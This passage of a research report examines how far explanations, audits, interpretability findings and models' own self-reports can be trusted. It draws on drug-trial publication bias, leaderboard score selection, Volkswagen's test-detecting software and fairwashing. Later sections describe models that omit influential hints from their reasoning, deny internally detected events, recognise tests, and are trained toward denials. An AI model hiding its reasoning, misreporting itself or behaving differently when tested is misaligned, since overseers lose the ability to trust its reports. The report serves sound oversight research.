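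The bank can act on this preference if it has enough explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues argue that it has plenty, because a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. Income, age and postcode may affect the result in combination, and there is no single correct way to divide the combined effect among them. Every explanation method has to adopt some rule for dividing it, and many rules are reasonable.

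Bordt and colleagues illustrate the provider's choice of explanation with a model that predicts from 12 facts about a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They applied four explanation methods to the same prediction. One version of SHAP, a method that compares a person with a reference population, gave a large role to age. DiCE, which looks for changes to the facts that would alter the prediction, put most weight on capital gains. A second version of SHAP and LIME, a method that examines how the prediction responds to small changes, produced two other explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree that the methods measure different things, and say this is why the provider can choose among explanations.

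The provider can also choose a method's settings. In a well-known set of German credit data, a single method can produce more than 100 different answers for each applicant about what would have changed the decision. Third, the provider can choose the model itself, since models that perform about equally well can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues trained two models to predict how patients' diabetes would progress. Their predictions agreed in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even for a patient whose predictions agreed. Finally, the provider can choose the reference population. In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved nearly all the responsibility from one feature to another.

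A provider can make these choices to suit itself without falsifying anything. Other researchers have built models designed to make explanation methods produce misleading results, but the bank needs only ordinary software and defensible settings.

To check even that the bank's explanations are consistent with its model, an outside examiner must be able to put cases to the model and see its decisions. With that access, she can test for discrimination directly, on data she chooses, and no longer needs the explanations. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out crude manipulation, but she still could not determine which of several sound explanations was correct, because none of them is uniquely correct.

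According to Bordt and colleagues, the hope that explanations will create trust rests on an analogy with people. We come to trust an adviser who repeatedly gives us explanations that we or other experts can test. The repetition matters because an adviser who expects to deal with us again has something to lose if we discover that an explanation was false. An applicant who receives one letter from a bank and cannot test its claims has neither of these reasons for trust.

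### How far this applies to evidence from inside a model

Bordt and colleagues studied small models that make decisions from tables of personal data, so a further inference is needed to apply their argument to the mechanistic evidence of 2025 and 2026, which concerns the internal workings of large language models. A developer of a large language model makes much the same choices as the provider in their argument. It chooses between probes, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, and then chooses the layer and the thresholds. It also decides which saved copy of the model to examine, and on which prompts or transcripts. The evidence is similarly ambiguous, since rival accounts of a circuit can fit the same patching experiments.

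Some mechanistic claims are less flexible than a statement that income counted against an applicant. If researchers say that suppressing a certain component will stop a model from recognising safety tests, an experiment can prove them wrong. There may be several good explanations of why a model would invent an experiment, but the computer's logs can show whether it ran the experiment. The argument therefore applies most strongly to labels and summaries, such as the statement that a feature represents "deception", and less strongly to tested predictions.

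The advice to ignore explanations and test the model directly also works less well for language models. An examiner of a loan model can vary a few dozen facts about an applicant, but nobody can try every prompt that a language model might receive, so behavior triggered by something as simple as a date can go unnoticed. Internal evidence can suggest what to test, which makes it useful even to an examiner who doesn't trust the company that supplied it, because she can run the test herself.

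Researchers at a developer want their tools to reveal as much as possible while they are trying to repair a model. When the company later decides which of their results to put in a launch document, its interests differ from the reader's, so the selection can mislead even if the research was good. Claims that a model lacks some property are especially vulnerable to this, because the developer decides where to search as well as how to describe what it found.

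### Drug trials and a leaderboard

Outsiders normally can't measure how much a company has distorted the evidence by choosing which results to publish, because they would need the unpublished results. Antidepressants are an exception. Companies seeking US approval for a drug must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare the results the FDA saw with those available to doctors in journals.

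*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's assessments of 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, with what journals published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested a positive result, and only three were reported as negative or questionable. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA considered only 51% positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did.

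The comparison cannot show whether companies withheld the negative trials or journals rejected them, but the effect on the reader is the same. The distortion also depended little on invented data. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including these 74. Ten of the negative trials were published as positive because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could not have detected this without the FDA's files.

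A more recent case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

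Choosing the highest of several scores raises the expected result even if the versions are equally good, because every score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

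The uncertainty in the first pair of scores was about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95% range and the errors follow a bell curve, publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 21. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so the best score may also have belonged to a better model. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their test with identical copies does not depend on anyone's opinion of Meta.

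Interpretability reports are more like the leaderboard than the drug trials, because no regulator has a complete file of the analyses a developer ran. Searching a model's internals also gives a company more results to choose from than testing 27 versions of a model, because a team can train hundreds of probes in an afternoon and keep the one with the most reassuring result.

### Registering the analysis in advance

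Medicine's main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record, before they begin, what they will measure and which result will count as success. Medical journals began to require this for clinical trials in 2005, and a 2007 law made registration and the reporting of results compulsory for many trials in the United States. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up to the 2008 study, looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

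The new rules probably helped, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have contributed. But the rules were weak and still allowed selective reporting. Of the 15 negative trials, six were never published. Two others were published only in a joint article, which used a different method for handling dropouts and reported a significant benefit for the two trials combined. Their separate, unfavourable results appeared on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues also found that enforcement was lax, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

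A plan for an interpretability report would specify the copy of the model, the tools, the layers, the prompts, and the reading that would count as finding a mechanism. A duty to report every analysis would then require the developer to publish every result. To see how much difference this could make in the example at the start of this section, suppose that each of the five methods gives an all-clear for 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, that the methods err independently, and that the developer never falsifies a result. Suppose also that a reader starts with even odds that the model is safe.

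| What the developer does | What the reader sees | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and runs one method | One all-clear | 0.76 |
| Runs five and publishes one favourable result | One all-clear | 0.55 |
| Runs five and must publish them all | Five all-clears | More than 0.99 |
| Runs five and must publish them all | One all-clear and four detections | Less than 0.001 |

In the first two rows the reader sees the same document, and without a registered plan cannot tell which row applies. A reader who assumes the first row applies will be far too confident. The duty to report everything also helps an honest developer with a safe model, because readers can give all five of its all-clears their full weight. It also restores the conditions for unravelling, because once a plan lists five analyses, readers know that five results exist and can be suspicious if one is missing.

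Preregistration would be easier to evade here than in medicine, because a developer can run its probes privately, see which ones give favorable results, and file a plan containing only those, whereas a drug company cannot secretly run a large trial before registering it. To prevent this, the developer would have to file the plan before it had access to the finished model, or someone else would have to control that access. Singh and colleagues proposed a version of the second arrangement for Chatbot Arena, where the site runs the tests. They suggested that it permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on how many private versions each company can test, for instance three at a time.

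A strict rule could also discourage useful research. Interpretability researchers often discover things by looking around without a plan, and a developer that had to publish every failed probe might try fewer. It could still publish unplanned findings if it labelled them as unplanned and readers gave them less weight. Some medical and other journals offer a related option called Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and methods, and the journal makes a preliminary decision on publication, before the study begins. More than 300 journals offered it by late 2021, though few of the major medical ones did. In interpretability, this would let outsiders object to a weak search before anyone knew its result.

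That review matters because full reporting does not correct a poor choice of investigation. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example could have registered his plan, followed it exactly and published every result, and the judge would still have convicted 30 innocent people.

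## Explanations and test results made to mislead

Registering a plan and publishing every result helps readers only if the results are genuine. A source can still rig a test, or construct an explanation that hides what its model does. The car industry has a well-documented case of a rigged test.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

US regulators test new car models in a laboratory, where they measure the exhaust while the car follows a fixed driving pattern on rollers. The Justice Department says Volkswagen falsely certified that its diesel cars met US emissions standards for each model year from 2009 to 2016, and marketed them as "clean diesel". According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in about 590,000 cars detected when an emissions test was under way and turned on the full emissions controls only then. In normal driving, the cars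 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health.

In spring 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on Californian motorways, city streets and mountain roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed the California regulator's laboratory test, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of 0.043, so the first emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and the second roughly 13 to 54 times as much. The road tests began with warm engines, so the extra emissions that cold engines usually produce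 could not explain the difference.

The engineers were not looking for fraud. The organisation behind the study wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, according to a timeline by the university's emissions research centre (CAFEE, 2019). The project award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The 2014 report did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens. The third car mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain route, so a high reading on the road was not enough to identify the cause.

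Volkswagen at first denied using such software. Its engineers admitted it to the Californian regulator on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university submitted its report. That November, the EPA accused the company of using similar software in larger engines from model years 2014 to 2016. Volkswagen then disclosed that the software had been in all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* describes a "decade-long scheme", for which the company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty.

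The road test helped expose Volkswagen's deception because the cars' software did not recognise it as a test. Independence from the company was not enough, since the cars had passed in a Californian laboratory that Volkswagen did not control either. The road readings did not show the cause, and regulators had to investigate further before anyone outside the company knew it.

### Fairwashing

A company can also mislead people with an explanation of its model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) studies the case of a company that makes unfair decisions with a model too complicated for outsiders to follow. When people complain, the company gives them a short list of rules that supposedly describes how the model decides. The rules look fair and usually lead to the same decisions as the model. This research is older than most of the evidence in this report, and its models, which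 made yes-or-no predictions from tables of personal data, were much simpler than today's language models.

Fidelity is the share of decisions on which the rules agree with the model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often they receive a particular decision, so a value of 0.13 means a gap of 13 percentage points. One model, which used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The researchers found rules with a fidelity of 90.8% but an unfairness of only 0.058. Another model, which predicted whether offenders in Florida would reoffend, had an unfairness of 0.17 between racial groups. The best misleading rules for that model had an unfairness of 0.080, but their fidelity was only 74.8%, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

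An auditing tool that ranks the factors behind decisions gave similarly reassuring results. It ranked gender second in the income model but last in the rules. The researchers also looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and whose closest neighbours in the data showed unequal treatment of men and women. For every woman, they found an explanation that agreed with her rejection and showed no unfairness among those neighbours.

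High fidelity offers little protection because rules that disagree with a model on only a few decisions can hide a large gap between men and women. Suppose a model decides about 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Each decision on which the rules differ from the model can reduce the apparent gap by 0.001. Reducing it by more than half, from 0.13 to 0.058, could take as few as 72 differences, and the rules would still match the model on 96.4% of decisions.

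Testing such an explanation on people it was not designed for may not expose it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four kinds of model and data on income, reoffending, bank marketing and credit card defaults. They could always find an explanation less than half as unfair as the model, with a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit. The explanations did about as well on a second group of people. A drop in fidelity exposed a few of them, but most would have gone unnoticed.

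Many of the misleading explanations also fit models they were not built for. One that matched 95% of a neural network's decisions on income also matched 94%, 95% and 93% of the decisions of three other models. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar decisions, which makes this result less surprising. A company could therefore replace its model and keep using the old misleading explanation. The explanations did not always transfer successfully, and some combinations of models failed to meet the fairness target.

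The 2021 study suggests a more useful check, which is to calculate how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that closely match a model. If some make the model look fair and others make it look unfair, a company's fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair. The check also measures the freedom of choice that Bordt and colleagues described. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a model's owner can also make widely used attribution methods hide the model's bias.

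The problem with fidelity may affect evidence from inside a language model too, though the percentages in these studies don't apply to such evidence. A natural language autoencoder's training also rewards only a close reconstruction of its input, so its text could score well and still mislead a reader.

### Auditors who can only ask questions

An auditor could ignore the company's explanations and question the model directly. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude that even this cannot prove that a model reaches its decisions in the same way for different groups. They argue that any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will fail to distinguish some unfair model from a fair one. Their proof uses a hypothetical model that behaves fairly on the auditor's questions and unfairly on everyone else's,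 much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory.

The proof requires the model to distinguish the auditor's questions from ordinary ones, so it has less force if the auditor's questions look like any customer's. Popoola and Sheppard's second argument does not depend on this. Ordinary data show each person in only one group, so they don't show whether the model would have reasoned differently about the same person in another group, which is a question about cause and effect. Neither argument rules out evidence from inside the model.

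*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) examines how much a company can hide by answering an auditor's questions dishonestly. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether they resemble those of a competent, honest model. If the company knows how the auditor will judge honesty, perhaps because the auditor relies on a public dataset, it can always find answers that pass both checks. An auditor with private data can catch some manipulation, but in experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups.

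Asking more questions did not always prevent a company from hiding unfairness. When the task was to judge whether someone in a photograph was smiling, the amount a company could hide fell to zero as the number of questions increased. In the three other tests, it could still hide some. Competent models usually give the same answers about smiles, so altered answers stand out, but on a harder task altered answers look like ordinary mistakes. Interpretability is closer to the harder tasks, because methods often give conflicting results about what is going on inside a model even when they are applied honestly. A manipulated result could easily go unnoticed among them.

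A company may need to alter very few answers to mislead an auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that two false answers out of 400 can hide a gap of one percentage point between groups of equal size. They propose making the company answer a much longer list of questions without knowing which answers the auditor will read. The auditor also includes some questions for which it already knows the model's real answers.

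The benefit varied widely. In the calculation for reoffending and race, a company that didn't know which answers mattered would have to falsify 156 on the long list, compared with 39 if it did know. With 50 known answers, the auditor's chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate speech dataset in which one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The company still knows the long list, so the audit provides little evidence about anything the list leaves out.

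Finally, a company could answer every question honestly and then change the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap between two groups' approval rates could change if the new model must give the same answers as the old one on every case the auditor checked. Suppose a model approves half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women. Even if the auditor chooses the best 200 cases to check, the company could switch to a model that approves one group 80 percentage points more often than the other. Checking 600 cases would reduce this gap to 40 points. These figures assume that the company can build a model with any pattern of decisions. In experiments with ordinary types of model, the possible change was smaller but did not disappear.

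### What exposed the manipulation

Godinot and colleagues also describe a real case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were using Meta's public database of advertisements to look for scams. Meta monitored which keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that appeared. The regulators then found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying its advertisers systematically.

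| Case | Who controlled the test | Did the source know about it? | What outsiders could measure | What exposed the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Regulators | Yes, its software recognised the laboratory test | Exhaust on the road | Road measurements, followed by an investigation and an admission |
| Meta's advertisements | Regulators chose the searches, but Meta ran the database | Yes, it monitored the searches | Results of searches Meta did not expect | Documents reported by Reuters |
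| Fairwashing studies | The company, which wrote the explanation | Yes, it was answering a complaint | The model's decisions about different groups | Nothing, as the researchers created the examples themselves |
| Simulated fairness audits | The auditor chose the questions, but the company answered them | Yes | Answers gathered privately or as an ordinary customer | Mismatches with the auditor's private information, in some cases |

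In every case, the source knew what the test would look like. Surprise seems to have mattered more than formal control, since regulators were misled even though they ran Volkswagen's laboratory test and chose the searches in Meta's database. Outside measurement doesn't always expose a deception either, because Meta manipulated the measurements that Japanese regulators were making themselves. The real cases may also give too hopeful a picture, because the table can include only manipulations that somebody discovered.

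The engineers in West Virginia had several advantages over someone checking an interpretability report. They could test cars in normal use, measure the exhaust directly, and compare it with a legal limit in grams. Customers of a language model can't measure its activations, but they can test its behaviour without announcing the test. If a finding predicts behaviour, they can check that prediction with something like a road test.

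A language model may learn to recognise a test without its developer intending it, whereas somebody at Volkswagen had to write software to do this. A developer could therefore publish misleading test results in good faith. Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, but outsiders cannot normally repeat that experiment.

### What this costs an honest developer

Most of this research shows that manipulation is possible but does not show that it is common. Almost any evidence could be fake, so the mere possibility of manipulation is no reason to ignore a report. But even a small probability of manipulation sharply limits how much confidence anyone can gain from a very good test.

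Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is safe, and that 95% of safe models pass a test. The table compares tests of different quality. In the last column, the reader also thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer would rig the test if its model were unsafe. An unsafe model would pass a rigged test 95% of the time.

| Unsafe models that pass an honest test | Chance that a model is unsafe after passing, with no rigging | The same chance, with a 5% risk of rigging |
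|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 26% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The risk of rigging hardly matters for the weak test, because honest errors are far more common, but it accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt about the best test. Improving the best test would barely help, since even a perfect one would leave the chance at almost 5%. An honest developer could therefore spend years making its tools more accurate and gain little trust from outsiders. It would gain more by letting someone else run the existing tools in a way it could not foresee or influence.

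This skepticism is warranted only for favorable results, since a company has little reason to rig a test to make its own model fail.

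## The model's account of itself

Outsiders can seldom run a developer's tools, but anyone with a chat window can ask its model why it gave an answer, or whether it has a mechanism for deceiving users, and can then rephrase the question and ask again. In the example, the model's "no" added almost no evidence to the developer's announcement, because training could have produced that answer whether or not it was true. The answer would be stronger evidence if the model had some access to its own workings and based the answer on them.

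### Whether a model can testify

Definitions of testimony usually require that the speaker intends to communicate something. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a philosophy thesis, argues that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, add that testimony depends on social norms that bind only people. They draw on Paul Faulkner's theory, in which a listener expects the speaker to be honest because the listener is relying on the speaker, and a speaker who lets the listener down loses credibility. A language model has no such credibility to lose, so they reject even Freiman and Miller's intermediate category of quasi-testimony.

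They also cite Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that a machine whose output departed from its inner state would simply have broken down, whereas a person can believe one thing and say another. Experiments in 2026 make this hard to accept for language models. In some of them, a model's activations registered an event that its output then denied. Nothing had malfunctioned, since ordinary training seems to have produced the denial. Whether or not such a denial counts as insincere, it misleads a listener in the same way that an insincere one would.

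Other philosophers would widen the concept of testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends a notion of AI testimony that does not take humans as the standard, and considers quasi-testimony unnecessary. As a compromise, the thesis suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers without claiming that they are. A reader could then ask about a model the questions Goldman's novice asks about an expert, such as how often it has been right and who gains if people believe it.

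The compromise is a good source of questions, but it doesn't give the model the benefit of the doubt that a human stranger might deserve. Burge defended that benefit by arguing that lying needs a special motive, but a model can give a false account of itself without one, because its training rewarded similar-sounding answers.

Whether a model can testify matters most on Moran's assurance view. If a model cannot take responsibility for the truth of what it says, its denial does not give readers the special reason for belief that a person's word does. The developer could vouch for the model's statements, but readers would then be relying on the developer's assurance again. For Hume or Fricker, it matters much less whether the statements count as testimony. On their views, readers need to know whether a model's statements about itself are reliable, and researchers can partly measure that.

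### Whether models mention what influenced them

Nobody can directly observe the true cause of most outputs, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation is faithful often plant a cause themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025, and repeats it on other models. Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example by suggesting that the user favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer, so detail was not a sign of candour. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

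Young ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less than someone who also reads the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed a model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. The study searched for keywords, so it may have counted reasoning that mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence on the answer. The reasoning may therefore disclose that influence less often than these figures suggest.

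Models may also report some influences and not others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Because acknowledgment can vary this much between types of hint, a model's record on exam hints can't establish whether it would mention an aim to deceive.

Hint tests are becoming less informative anyway, because newer models are harder to sway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. In their experiment, a model judges a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the observer's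 errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decided. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the vehicle continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

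### Whether a model knows more than an observer

A model's explanation can be useful even if the model has no inside knowledge, because an outsider might have written one just as good. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. You know that you are hungry, for instance, without watching your own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example of how easily a model can seem to have such access. In earlier research, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, so it was apparently judging by the text, as any reader could.

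A fairer test compares the model with an observer that has the same information. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a copy of a model to predict what would happen if researchers replaced some of the original's activations or removed a hint from its prompt, then trained a different model on the same material. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained each of two small models on data about itself and on data about the other, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour.

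| Test | Model on itself | Another model on it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: effect of replacing activations, exact answers | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Li and colleagues: effect of removing a hint, exact answers | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Mayne and colleagues: gain from explanations, GPT-5 models | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Mayne and colleagues: gain from explanations, Gemma 3 models | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Karvonen and colleagues: effect of editing a prompt | No advantage | No disadvantage |

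Any advantage a model has in explaining itself may come from being similar to the model it explains, rather than from being the same model. In another test by Li and colleagues, models described what individual learned features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and an unrelated model of the same size scored 70.3. The skill also had to come from training, since the model in the hint test gave exact answers only 8.9% of the time beforehand.

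The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one study it cites, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their verdicts matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. It also cites classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, published in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. An inaccurate self-explanation is therefore not in itself a sign of deceit.

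### Planting a thought

Researchers can also create an internal state in a model and ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments of this kind at Anthropic, first released in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey used the difference to represent the concept and added it to the model's activations in a separate conversation. Lindsey told the model there that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one.

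A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because a model that had already mentioned the concept could have inferred the answer from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same concepts did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. It did much worse without the explanation in the prompt. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave two responses in 50 that suggested it had noticed the injection.

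In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. If Lindsey had also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, the model said it had meant to write the word. This suggests that the model consults its earlier activations when it reports an intention, which is the kind of causal link that Šekrst found missing in small models. A developer, or anyone else who can alter the activations, may therefore be able to change what the model says it intended.

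In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that models in such experiments notice only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some topic, but left its activations alone. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Claude's pattern of results in the original test, often reported injected thoughts in the new condition too. The models could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations, even when the question offered prompt manipulation as a possible answer. The researchers had no access to the Claude model in the original study. They concluded that success in the original test does not establish introspection, and left open whether models are capable of it.

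*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) takes a more favourable view after tracing how detection works inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Some components respond to a disturbance in the activations and suppress others that produce a default "no". Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Tests on another open model suggest that the ability appears when developers train a model to prefer some answers to others, but not when they only train it to imitate good answers.

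These two studies are compatible, because a model could have an elaborate mechanism for detecting disturbances and still be unable to tell where they came from. Neither suggests that a model could detect its own tendency to deceive. Such a tendency would be part of how the model normally works, so there might be no disturbance to detect.

### What training and motive do to the answer

Training may also stop a model from reporting what it does detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the activation pattern that drives Gemma's refusals raised its detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn during training to deny having thoughts or internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between detection and reporting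 in a Qwen model. It denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

A developer could therefore train its model to make more denials without changing the underlying facts. Training can also make models more candid. Barez and colleagues describe studies in which models trained to disclose hidden objectives reported them with high accuracy. But readers who doubt the developer cannot know which kind of training it chose.

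The models in these experiments also had no obvious reason to hide the planted concepts or the hints. A model that deceives its users would have a reason to hide the deception, so self-explanations may be least reliable in the models that most need checking. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations that are fairly faithful in ordinary conditions stay faithful when a model gains by misleading people.

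A model's denial that it has a deceptive mechanism would be weak evidence of safety even if the model had no motive to lie. Suppose a model could detect such a mechanism in itself as often as Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts, and always reported what it detected. An unsafe model would still deny having one 80% of the time. If a safe model always denies it, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, which raises the probability of safety from 0.60 after the developer's announcement to 0.65. If the unsafe model hides whatever it detects, the denial is no evidence of safety.

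An admission would again be much stronger evidence. Finding no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. Even at that rate, an unsafe model that admitted what it detected would be nearly seven times as likely as a safe one to say yes.

### Checking a self-report

Barez and colleagues recommend four ways to check what a model says about itself. The most direct is to remove or change whatever the model cites as a cause and see whether its behaviour changes. An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues shows how this works. When Gemma 3 27B explained a short program, it said that the function randomNum(max, min) would return numbers from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The investigators thought the names "max" and "min" might have misled the model, so they changed them to "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared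 in one of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. A full automated investigation, with several such experiments, costs about one or two dollars.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single run would not have been enough. The check can also mislead because an edit may change several things at once. If either of two features would have been enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, even though the model was right to cite it. And a successful test shows that the cited feature mattered, but the model may have left out other causes.

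Researchers can also compare a self-report with the results of interpretability tools, but this may help less than expected. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. The predictor did no better when it could also use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations. Such tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted quirks, where the quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. In natural cases, the texts produced by the natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour. But when the feature did cause the behaviour, the texts described that causal link for only 0.6% of the claims.

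A model's agreement with an interpretability tool can also be less independent than it looks. Li and colleagues trained models to give answers that interpretability tools had generated. A model trained this way might repeat a tool's mistakes, in which case its agreement with that tool would add little evidence. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings people must always use more rigorous techniques to validate such models' answers.

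A third check is to ask the same question in different words. If the model's account changes, at least one version is wrong. A consistent account is only weak evidence that the account is true, because a model can learn to repeat a false denial for every phrasing.

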